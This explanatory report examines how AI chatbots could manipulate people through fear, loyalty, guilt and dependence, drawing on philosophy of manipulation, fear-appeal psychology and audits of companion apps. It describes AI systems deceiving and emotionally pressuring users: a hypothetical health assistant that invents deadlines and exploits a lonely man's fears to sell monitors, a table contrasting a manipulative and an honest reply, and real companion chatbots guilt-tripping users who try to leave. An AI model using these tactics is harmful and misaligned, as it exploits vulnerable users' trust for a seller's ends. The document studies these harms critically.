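# Machiavellian persuasion by AI: how a system could use a person's fears, loyalties and dependence to influence them

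## What counts as manipulation, and what makes it Machiavellian?

Machiavellian persuasion by AI is the manipulation of a person by a conversational computer program through that person's fears, loyalties and dependence. Philosophers have argued for decades about what manipulation is, and psychologists began to study manipulative people in the 1950s, but the programs are newer. A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text, and it produces a reply by repeating that step. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of human writing. Then they train it on human feedback, in which people rate or compare its answers, to make the kinds of answers people preferred more likely. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user does not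 normally see.

Suppose Owen, who is sixty-one and lives alone, opens a health app late one evening. He has talked to its assistant most nights for a year. He writes that his chest has felt tight twice this week on the stairs and asks whether that means anything. The assistant answers that tightness during effort can be a sign of heart disease and that he should call a doctor now. Then it mentions the heart monitor that the company sells by subscription. Owen says he will think about it. The assistant replies that men who live alone sometimes lie undiscovered for days, that the discount ends at midnight, and that after the year they have had together it would be sad to see him give up on himself. It adds that nobody else knows his heart the way it does. The system prompt, which Owen cannot see, instructs the assistant to sell monitors.

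### Five kinds of influence

Everything the assistant wrote is persuasion in the widest sense, which covers any communication meant to change what a person believes or does, by fair or unfair means. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, point out that in this sense even threatening someone with a gun counts as persuasion. They reserve the word "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can reflect on and evaluate, which is usually called rational persuasion. The assistant's first answer is rational persuasion because it is honest, it gives Owen a reason to call a doctor, and he can check it or ignore it.

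The discount does not end at midnight. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false, so the assistant's claim is deception if a program can do anything deliberately (a question for later). The remark about men who live alone is harder to classify because it may well be true. But it gives Owen no information about his own chest or about what a monitor would do for him. If it persuades him, it does so by making him too frightened to weigh the purchase. Persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning instead of informing it is manipulation. Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation, but they stress that someone can also manipulate people with facts.

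Coercion, which is influence by threat or force, is more direct than manipulation. If the assistant had announced that the company would erase Owen's stored heart readings that night unless he subscribed, and his cardiologist needed them in the morning, Owen would have had only one acceptable option, but his reasoning would have been unimpaired. People who give in to a threat can explain why they did, whereas Susser and colleagues describe feeling manipulated as being unsure why one acted or whose ends the act served.

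That leaves the nudge, a term coined by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge is a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably shifts their behaviour without forbidding anything or much changing their economic incentives. A payment page with the yearly plan already ticked is an example. Susser and colleagues hold that a nudge manipulates when it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide, so a nutrition label is not manipulative but the ticked box may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, has a good answer to defenders of nudges, who sometimes argue that one plan or another has to come first on the page, so choosing which can do no harm. Some jostling is inevitable on a crowded subway car, but that does not excuse a passenger who shoves a rival for a job out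 through the closing doors.

### Hidden, faulty or careless

The phrase "bypassing reason" is imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, read strictly, it covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising (in the exaggerated form most people imagine). A looser reading would include even dressing up for an interview. Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what goes wrong in manipulation, and three of their answers bear most directly on chatbots.

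Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum consider concealment the fault in manipulation. A manipulator influences people without their awareness, or in ways that keep them from becoming aware of it. In their example, some friends show off fine martinis to someone who ought not to drink. This temptation is open, so the drinker can weigh it like any other consideration. Other friends quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the drinker is likely to see them. Only the second group manipulates, even though it leads the drinker to the better decision.

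Robert Noggle looks instead at the state the target ends up in. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant of its kind. Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to give them false beliefs, draw their attention away from what matters for the choice, or make them feel emotions that don't suit the situation. Plain pressure fits this account badly, since a person worn down by nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover pressure, arguing that someone who gives in to it acts against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Whether nagging works that way is still disputed.

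In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who chooses a method of getting another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they may have for it. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) renamed it indifference, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan with great care. On this view, a politician can manipulate people even with sound arguments, if he uses them only because they win votes.

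A true warning can frighten people without manipulating them. Susser and colleagues do not consider graphic pictures on cigarette packets manipulative, because smokers can see that the health authorities want to put them off smoking and roughly how the pictures do it. The same pictures would be manipulative if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to use them to drive smokers to drink. By Noggle's standard, the fear has to fit the danger. Owen's first answer passes every test if the assistant gave it because his symptom warranted it. If the assistant led with heart disease only because frightened people buy monitors, the fear would still be proportionate, so the answer would not be manipulative by Noggle's standard. But it would be by the other two accounts, because the sales purpose would be hidden and the assistant would have chosen its method without regard to Owen's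 reasons.

They divide differently over guilt trips made openly. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Mike does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York, and over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She cancels. Mike hides nothing, so Susser and colleagues accept that he did not manipulate her. In their view, if Janice could not resist, Mike coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted on a bad reason. This is hard to accept, since guilt trips are among the first things people mention when they talk about manipulation. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's trick would stop being manipulation once the customer saw through it, which puts the burden on victims. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this. They compare manipulating to deceiving, which requires success, rather than to lying, which does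 not, but for practical purposes they turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A failed trick can still be one of these, but that does not help with Mike's case, because he uses no trick.

Noggle's account also has difficulty with this case, because Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty. Mike is innocent by the standard Noggle proposed in 1996, which is what the influencer regards as fitting, but probably not if the standard is what actually fits, or what is good for the target, as Barnhill prefers. Noggle's 1996 standard is especially hard to apply to a chatbot, since it is unclear whether the program has any view about how guilty anyone should feel.

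Suppose a user, Owen, asks the assistant to call his poems wonderful. He knows what he is getting, so nothing is hidden, unless the praise also serves to keep him subscribed. By Noggle's test, whether this is manipulation depends on whether he ends up believing the praise. By Klenk's definition, it looks like manipulation from the start, because the assistant chooses the compliments for their effect, regardless of whether the poems give Owen any reason for pride. That need not be a criticism, since Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself and suspects that it is often permissible, for instance with small children. It still seems odd to say that a man who asks for a pep talk and gets one has been manipulated, though the praise becomes a problem once he forgets that he asked for it.

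No account gets all of this right, and some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, conclude that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions ever will. The looser definition, persuasion that bypasses or impairs reasoning, works well enough for most purposes. Under it, a guilt trip can count as manipulation even when everyone can see it. Experimenters use a similar definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason.

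### Can a program manipulate?

"Deliberately" is the awkward word there. It is far from obvious that anything in a calculation of likely text amounts to an intention.

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation requires someone who intends it. They argue that people expect some causes of their choices to lie outside their awareness, but do not expect anyone to meddle with those choices. On this view, a program without intentions cannot manipulate, and the manipulators are the humans behind it. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes this reading, in which people who complain that an algorithm manipulates them may be speaking loosely about its designers or the company that employs them. This reading fits Owen's case, because somebody wrote that system prompt.

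It suits other cases less well, such as one where the assistant has no instruction about monitors and picked up its guilt-inducing lines in training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) focuses on cases like this, where a system learns manipulative behaviour that its designers never intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a simpler example, an algorithm that tries many versions of a web page and keeps whichever holds users longest. It could easily settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

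Klenk thinks a system can manipulate people without intending to. He argued that the algorithms that curate social media feeds manipulate their users because they do not intend their means of influence to reveal the users' reasons. His 2024 version replaces intention with function. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers had in mind. Some human cases also support the view that manipulation doesn't require intention. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and so makes them feel guilty, without consciously meaning to. If Joan is manipulating them, the lack of a conscious plan does not by itself show that a machine isn't manipulative. Klenk's view might count a great many generative systems as manipulative, which he lists as an unsolved problem.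 There are also intermediate views, such as that programs manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the designer is at fault for not taking enough care.

The choice between these answers matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but less for measurement. Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition, but they count manipulative cues, which are recognisable moves in a message such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. Counting these cues doesn't require finding an intention inside the model.

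### Machiavellianism

This report uses "Machiavellian" in the sense it has in personality psychology, which has little to do with Niccolò Machiavelli's politics. In 1955 the psychologist Richard Christie set out to study people who manipulate others, having found plenty of writing about the followers of movements but very little about the leaders. He expected manipulators to feel little for other people, care little about conventional morality, be free of gross mental illness, and be more interested in getting things done than in any ideology. He and Florence Geis developed the MACH-IV, a questionnaire in which respondents mark how far they agree with each of twenty statements, and published their results in *Studies in Machiavellianism* in 1970. A high scorer tends to agree that people should keep their real reasons to themselves unless sharing them is useful, and to disagree that most people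 are basically good and kind. In Christie and Geis's experiments, high scorers cheated more in games, manipulated others more, and stayed more detached while doing so.

Much of this has no clear counterpart in a language model. Coldness and freedom from mental illness describe a person's mind, and a model's answers to the MACH-IV would only be more text. But a model can show the same pattern of conduct, choosing words for their effect on one particular listener and using warmth or truth only where they help. Owen's assistant behaves like this whatever goes on inside it. Such conduct is close to Klenk's indifference, but it is also calculated to fit the individual. Researchers can look for it in transcripts, and one set of tests for deception, manipulation and power-seeking in models is called MACHIAVELLI.

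### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Even if Owen shrugs all of it off and goes to bed, Akbulut and colleagues would say that the assistant has harmed him. They distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to get round someone's judgement, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does and the change is bad for them. If Owen buys the monitor and it catches a dangerous heart rhythm, there is process harm but no outcome harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, draw a related contrast between the money people lose to online manipulation and the deeper damage to their autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. Legislators have leaned towards outcomes. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

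Not everyone accepts that manipulation is always harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has left an abusive partner in her mind but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision to leave. Many people would think the friend was justified but still wish he had found a way that didn't involve manipulation, which suggests that it does some harm, outweighed here by the good end. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, so autonomy has little to do with whether manipulation is wrong. Cohen thinks that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it is used to put nervous people at ease. Neither argument does much to justify a program that frightens a man with chest pain into buying a subscription.

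Process harm and outcome harm need different measurements. Propensity is how often a system attempts manipulation, usually measured as the share of its messages that contain a manipulative cue, and Akbulut and colleagues use it as a stand-in for process harm. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after contact with the system, compared with a control group, and it stands in for outcome harm. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, they found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Efficacy also doesn't measure fairness, since a model may change many minds with good evidence and never manipulate anyone. Akbulut and colleagues call their own measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments and manipulative cues may both have contributed to the change.

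### Fear, loyalty and dependence

People use nearly all of the tactics in the assistant's sales talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists ten everyday tactics, including heightening a fear, making someone feel guilty, threatening to withdraw a friendship, and making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's. The assistant used similar tactics on Owen in a single reply. The remark about men who lie undiscovered for days played on his fear. The appeal to the year they had spent together played on his loyalty, the sense of being bound to someone and owing them something. The claim that nobody else knew his heart so well played on his dependence, a person's reliance on a system for something they value and cannot easily get elsewhere.

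## How does fear change what a person believes and does?

Psychologists have studied fear as a means of persuasion since the 1950s, mostly in campaigns against smoking, drink-driving and disease. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that warns people they will come to harm unless they do what it recommends. Frightening people often works, but some people ignore the message. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953: people stop paying attention, turn on whoever is delivering the message, or forget it and play the danger down. Anyone who wants to use fear, honestly or not, has to avoid setting off these defences.

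### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain when people act on a warning and when they defend themselves against it. The model first appeared in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes it as two judgements that a person makes in turn.

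People first judge the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the danger seems minor or remote, they stop there and the message has no effect. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and inexpensive, but the public hardly responded. People underestimated how serious radon was and tended to believe that their own homes had less of it than average.

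People who do feel threatened then judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't tell them, they rely on experience and existing beliefs. Witte thinks people weigh this efficacy against the threat, sometimes without noticing. A sunbather who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will put some on. Witte calls this danger control, and while it lasts, more fear produces more precaution.

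The other possibility is that the threat comes to outweigh the remedy, at what Witte calls the critical point. Beyond it, people try to reduce their fear instead of the danger. The sunbather decides not to think about cancer, decides the risk is exaggerated, or gets angry and concludes that somebody is trying to manipulate him. Anger relieves his fear because a warning he has dismissed as a trick no longer frightens him, but his risk of cancer is unchanged.

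In Witte's model, increasingly severe warnings can first motivate and then discourage people with middling confidence in a remedy. A smoker who thinks he could probably quit may cut down after the first few warnings. If the warnings keep getting worse while his confidence stays the same, the model predicts that at some point he will give up trying and start avoiding the subject.

Reassurance can similarly fail because it addresses the threat when many people want to know about the remedy. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to calm their citizens by telling them their own countries' reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear plants, in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

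All of this concerns perceived threat and perceived efficacy, so a person who believes that an invented danger is real and that a useless remedy will work should respond as readily as one who has been told the truth.

### How well fear works

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 248 samples with 27,372 people. In each sample, experimenters gave some people a more frightening message than others, then compared the two groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.29, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the frightened group would be closer to the message's advice than a random person from the other group about 58 times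 in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

That average covers a wide range of results. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. Messages that recommended a single act, such as getting vaccinated, also had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that recommended something people had to keep doing, such as exercising. Messages worked slightly better on audiences with more women. Raising fear from moderate to high made no difference on average, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

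These comparisons are tentative because Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted the studies after they had been done. Vaccination experiments differ from exercise experiments in many ways besides how often people have to act. Only 71 of the 248 samples included any measure of how afraid people felt, so disgust or guilt may have caused part of the effect.

In one experiment in the pool, Smart and Fejer (1974) gave people warnings about marijuana and about a fictional drug. The marijuana warnings had slightly negative effects on both users and non-users, while the warning about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, which is very large for this field. People already had their own ideas about marijuana, but all they knew about the fictional drug was what the experimenters told them.

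### Does fear work without a remedy?

Researchers still disagree about what happens when a message frightens people without telling them how to avoid the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that such messages backfire, from a weak claim, that they work less well. Their averages support the weak claim, and they found no condition under which fear appeals reliably backfired.

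Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion using much stricter selection criteria. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Tannenbaum and colleagues mostly measured what messages contained, whereas Witte's prediction is about what people believe. People can be confident in a remedy even when the message has no efficacy statement. For example, most people already know that they can fasten a seat belt and that it will help, so a frightening message about car crashes can leave this out.

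Results from individual experiments conflict. In a 2000 study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, some people read that getting help would be easy and others read that it would probably be difficult. Fear had an effect of 1.40 in the first group and −0.60 in the second, so the frightened people in the second group did less than the comparison group. Witte would expect this result, but there were only 22 people in each comparison. In a 1987 study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, the frightening message worked at least as well with no efficacy statement as with two.

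The kind of efficacy a message mentions may also matter. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons and found an overall effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals that said the remedy works had a larger effect (0.35) than those that didn't mention whether it works (0.18). Telling people they could carry out the remedy added nothing, but this finding is weak because only one experiment varied self-efficacy by itself. The analysis also shares many studies and an author with the 2015 one, so it isn't independent confirmation.

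Researchers also disagree about whether fear changes behaviour at all. Kok, Peters and colleagues reviewed the research in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) and concluded that it does not support positive effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after a frightening presentation than after an ordinary one.

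Fear seems fairly effective at changing what people think and intend to do, but its effect on what they actually do is less certain. This is a bigger problem for a health campaign, which may need people to keep up a tedious habit for years, than for someone who wants a single payment and can put the payment button directly under the warning.

### Threat, remedy and deadline

A manipulator can use Witte's model without changing it. The first step is to make the threat seem greater, which doesn't require lying. Tannenbaum and colleagues quote a 1984 message in which researchers gave women a statistic about how common breast cancer is, then added "You also run that risk!" to make them feel more susceptible. A manipulator can likewise describe the worst outcome accurately and leave out how rare it is.

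The second step is to offer a remedy, because frightened people who see no way out may turn to denial or anger. Casting doubt on other remedies helps the manipulator make this one seem like the only option. The third step is to set a deadline, which makes it seem dangerous to spend time checking the manipulator's claims.

Suppose Helen, who is forty-four, tells the assistant in a health app that her left eyelid has been twitching for eight days. She also says that she is sleeping badly and that her father died of a brain tumour. The company behind the app sells an online neurological assessment. Eyelid twitches are common and usually come from tiredness, stress or too much coffee. They usually stop by themselves, though very occasionally a twitch that persists or spreads is an early sign of a nerve disorder. Here are two replies the assistant could give using these facts.

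| Part of the message | Manipulative reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A twitch like this can be the first sign of a serious neurological disease. | Very occasionally a twitch is an early sign of a nerve disorder. Nearly all of them are harmless. |
| Susceptibility | After what happened to your father, you of all people shouldn't ignore it. | Bad sleep is a common cause. It makes sense that your father's illness has made this frightening. |
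| Does the remedy work? | Our assessment will give you an answer. A doctor will probably just tell you to wait. | Rest and less coffee usually settle it. If it lasts another week or spreads, see a doctor. |
| Can she carry it out? | It takes four minutes and you can do it from bed. | You can start tonight, and it costs nothing. |
| Time | There are two places left this evening. | Nothing needs deciding tonight. If your face droops or feels weak, get emergency help at once. |

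The claim about the two places may be the only plain lie in the manipulative reply. A twitch can indeed be the first sign of a serious disease, and a doctor will probably tell Helen to wait, because waiting is the right thing to do. But the reply makes this good advice sound like neglect. Noggle's standard is that fear should fit the danger, so the reply would be manipulative even without the lie.

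The claim about the places is an example of scarcity, a limit on how many people can have something. False urgency is an invented limit on time. Both can also work through the fear of missing out, which has more to do with other people than with danger. Here both are meant to stop Helen from checking. She could ring her doctor in the morning, but she has been told the places will be gone by then, so a sensible delay feels like a risk to her health.

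Urgent advice can be honest. The honest reply tells Helen to get help at once if her face droops, and Owen's assistant was right to tell him to call a doctor now about his chest, because in both cases the time limit comes from the illness. In the manipulative reply it comes from the seller, and missing Wednesday's payment deadline won't make Helen's eyelid any worse.

The honest reply has every part that Witte recommends, including a threat. Someone looking only at the structure of the two messages would have trouble telling them apart. They differ in how common the disease is, which remedies they mention, and who set the deadline.

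The manipulative reply is also fairly restrained. If Tannenbaum and colleagues are right that moderate fear works as well as high fear, a more frightening message would be no more persuasive. If Witte is right, it might push Helen past the critical point, and she would close the app.

### What a conversation adds

A leaflet writer has to guess what readers fear. Witte advised finding out beforehand what an audience believes about a threat and its remedy, and designing the message around that. A conversational system doesn't need a survey, because people tell it what worries them. Helen mentioned her father without being asked. Even if she hadn't, she might have revealed her worry by asking the same question three times in different words or by writing at four in the morning.

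Helen's answers also show how she has reacted to a warning. If she writes that her eye is probably fine, she doesn't feel threatened enough to act. If she writes that she can't bear to think about it, she has begun to control her fear, and more talk of disease is likely to drive her away. If she writes that she can't afford the assessment, that suggests low self-efficacy, which the assistant could raise by offering an instalment plan. Unlike a leaflet, the assistant can respond differently in each case.

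A system that talks to Helen every day can return to the subject many times, but it isn't obvious that repetition would help it persuade her. Three of the older studies in the 2015 meta-analysis compared single with repeated exposure to a frightening message, and in all three the repeated version did worse. In one, by Kirscht and Haefner, the effect was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. Each of these comparisons included only 27 to 30 people per group, so chance could easily explain the decline. Repeated campaign messages are also weak evidence about a program that changes its approach each time. Experiments on tailored messages are more relevant, as is the finding by Akbulut and colleagues that fear cues from a chatbot were associated with less belief change.

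Tannenbaum and colleagues also suggest that a warning may work better from a close friend or a respected public body than from a company with something to sell. They couldn't test this, because most of the studies reported too little about the source. Helen's assistant belongs to a company but may sound to her like a friend. If she thinks of it as one, she could give its sales talk a trust she would never give an advertisement.

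### Fear in fraud

Fraudsters have long combined a threat, a remedy and a deadline. In the family emergency scam, a caller poses as a relative who has been arrested or hurt and needs money immediately. The threat is serious and personal, the remedy is a single payment, and the deadline leaves the victim no time to ask anyone else. Software that imitates the relative's voice removes one of the main reasons to doubt the caller. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission warned that scammers were using such software for this scam.

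In the same year Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call in which she heard what she took to be her teenage daughter sobbing. A man then demanded a ransom. The scam failed when other people reached her daughter, who was safe, while DeStefano kept him talking. A real kidnapper would have been coercing her, but this caller had no hostage and depended entirely on her believing that he did. Her certainty about the voice doesn't prove that software produced it, since a frightened parent might mistake a stranger's sobbing for her child's.

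Written fraud is easier to test. Phishing means sending messages that pose as trustworthy to get people to click a link or give up a password. In 2025 the news agency Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, had chatbots write phishing emails and sent them to older people who had volunteered for the test. A small minority clicked. Such emails could still be profitable, because a chatbot can write thousands of them for very little money. The test is weaker evidence about fear, since one of the emails advertised an invented charity for the elderly, and people may have clicked out of kindness or curiosity. To find out what fear contributes, researchers would have to send the same email with and without the alarming part and compare how many people click.

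## How do loyalty, guilt and politeness make it hard to refuse?

When Owen hesitated over the heart monitor, the assistant appealed to the year they had spent together. That year had nothing to do with the monitor, but bringing it up made refusing seem like letting a friend down. Frightened people at least want the remedy, whereas someone who acts out of loyalty or guilt may not want what is offered at all, and agrees because refusing feels like hurting someone.

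### Emotional blackmail

The clinical social worker Susan Forward popularised the term "emotional blackmail" for this kind of pressure and wrote a book about it with Donna Frazier. In her account, emotional blackmailers make people close to them feel afraid to cross them, obliged to give in, and guilty if they resist. She sorts blackmailers by their threats. Punishers threaten to hurt the other person, and self-punishers threaten to hurt themselves. Sufferers dwell on what they have given up and leave the other person feeling responsible. Tantalisers promise a reward that may never come.

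Companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends, partners or confidants, have produced lines that fit this scheme closely. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romances with chatbots, some on companion apps and some on general assistants. One woman's companion angrily blocked her when they argued, and she had to win it back. Another woman's companion said it would kill itself if she left. When a man mentioned he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better.

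Forward's scheme is a clinician's way of sorting cases. It hasn't been tested as a theory and doesn't predict who will give in. It is also easy to overuse, and the anthropologist Daniel Miller objects that popular psychology has turned the idea into a defence against any consideration for others. A mother who tells her son that she misses him may simply miss him, and if he has neglected her, some guilt is appropriate. A chatbot's appeal is harder to defend on these grounds because it depends on needs the program probably doesn't have.

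Guilt is useful between people who care about each other, which is partly why it is easy to exploit. The psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton argued in 1994 that guilt arises mainly in close relationships. It gets people to make amends and to pay attention to a partner they have neglected. It also lets a weaker partner who can't insist on something influence the other by showing that they are hurt.

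Reciprocity, the norm of returning what one has received, applies even between strangers. In a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Dennis Regan, a stranger secretly working for him brought some participants a free Coke and later asked them to buy raffle tickets. Those participants bought roughly twice as many as people who had received nothing. A chatbot can do small favours all day. Owen has had a year of patient answers at any hour, and if he feels he owes something for them, a subscription is an obvious way to repay it.

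### Manners towards machines

Oddly, loyalty, guilt and politeness can influence people even when they know they are talking to software. In 1994 Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people are polite to computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the experiment. A computer showed students twenty facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as though the students were reluctant to criticise the computer directly. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, the students denied having been polite to the computer when the researchers asked them afterwards.

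Nass and Byron Reeves explained such results with a theory called Computers Are Social Actors. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures praised people, asked them questions or took turns in a conversation, so people respond to these cues automatically, whatever they believe about the source. The theory also covers reciprocity. Youngme Moon had a computer ask people personal questions, such as what they felt most guilty about, and they answered more intimately when the computer had first disclosed something about itself.

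Heyselaar repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 people and found no sign of politeness, since the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. She suspects that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new, and that chatbots may lose this advantage too. That may happen, but the experiment is a poor guide to companion apps. These apps call themselves "I", use the person's name and mention emotions, whereas Nass had deliberately removed these and anything else humanlike from his computer. Heyselaar also concedes that her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected, in which case they could have been equally polite on both.

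A 2025 study by Lazebnik and colleagues provides better evidence that politeness fades. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports the study as finding that people become less polite during a conversation with an AI system, and that this happens faster than it does with other people.

A machine that asks for something is harder to ignore. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave 85 people the choice of switching off a robot they had just been working with. People were more inclined to leave it on if it objected. They hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine before objecting, perhaps because the objection surprised them.

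People can feel guilty about how they treat a program without believing that it is alive. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study of people who used ChatGPT or the companion app Replika, a 23-year-old man doubted that his chatbot was alive but said he would hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it".

### Twelve hundred goodbyes

Ending a conversation is a small refusal, and it is easy to study because every conversation ends. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined what companion apps do at this point. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said they were leaving instead of simply closing the app, which gave the chatbot a chance to respond.

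The researchers then tested six apps. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each chatbot before sending a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app, which gave 1,200 replies to the goodbyes. Two people read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

The most common tactic, used in about 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In about 21%, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, and in 20% it pressed the user to answer a question. It promised the user something for staying in 16%, used the language of physical restraint in 13%, and carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye in 3%. Some replies used more than one tactic.

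The share of manipulative replies varied widely between apps. It was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. These five average 37.4%, the figure most reports of the study quote. The sixth app, Flourish, is a mental health and wellness product, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. Including it would lower the average to 31%. De Freitas said in Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the rate was "much, much larger" than the team had expected.

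These percentages measure how often the chatbots tried to keep users from leaving, and only after a very short conversation with a stranger. In one way this reflects worse on the apps, because the chatbots begged users to stay when they had barely formed a relationship. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a clingy reply may have suited the character. It is unclear whether the companies told the chatbots to reply this way, trained them to do so by accident, or knew about it.

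### What kept people in the chat

The audit couldn't show whether the tactics work, so De Freitas and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their analysis plan before collecting data. They analysed data from 1,161 people, who each talked for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then had to choose one of three goodbyes, and Jessie answered with one of six replies picked at random. Five of the replies came from the apps, and the sixth was a friendly goodbye. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

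The table gives the averages. Its last column comes from a later experiment, in which other people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
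| Grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The researchers reported that manipulation raised engagement "up to 14x", the figure that reached the newspapers. That figure applies only to the most effective reply, and the baseline is very small. People who got a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages, so at least three-quarters of them sent none. The best tactic gained Jessie between three and four extra messages and about 80 seconds. The plea "I exist solely for you" gained less than one message and about 26 seconds.

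The set-up may also exaggerate the effect. The experimenters told participants to say goodbye once their required time was over, so participants weren't leaving to do something else. The comparison reply closed the conversation, whereas the manipulative replies all left it open, so an honest question might also have kept people in the chat.

This matters most for the winning line. The researchers classified it as fear of missing out, which usually means the worry that other people are enjoying something without you. Jessie's line hardly involves that worry. Jessie says there is more to hear but not what it is, and most people would answer a friend who did the same. The line isn't manipulative if the friend really has something to add. As a way to delay someone's departure, it is closer to what Forward calls tantalising, and it relies very little on loyalty.

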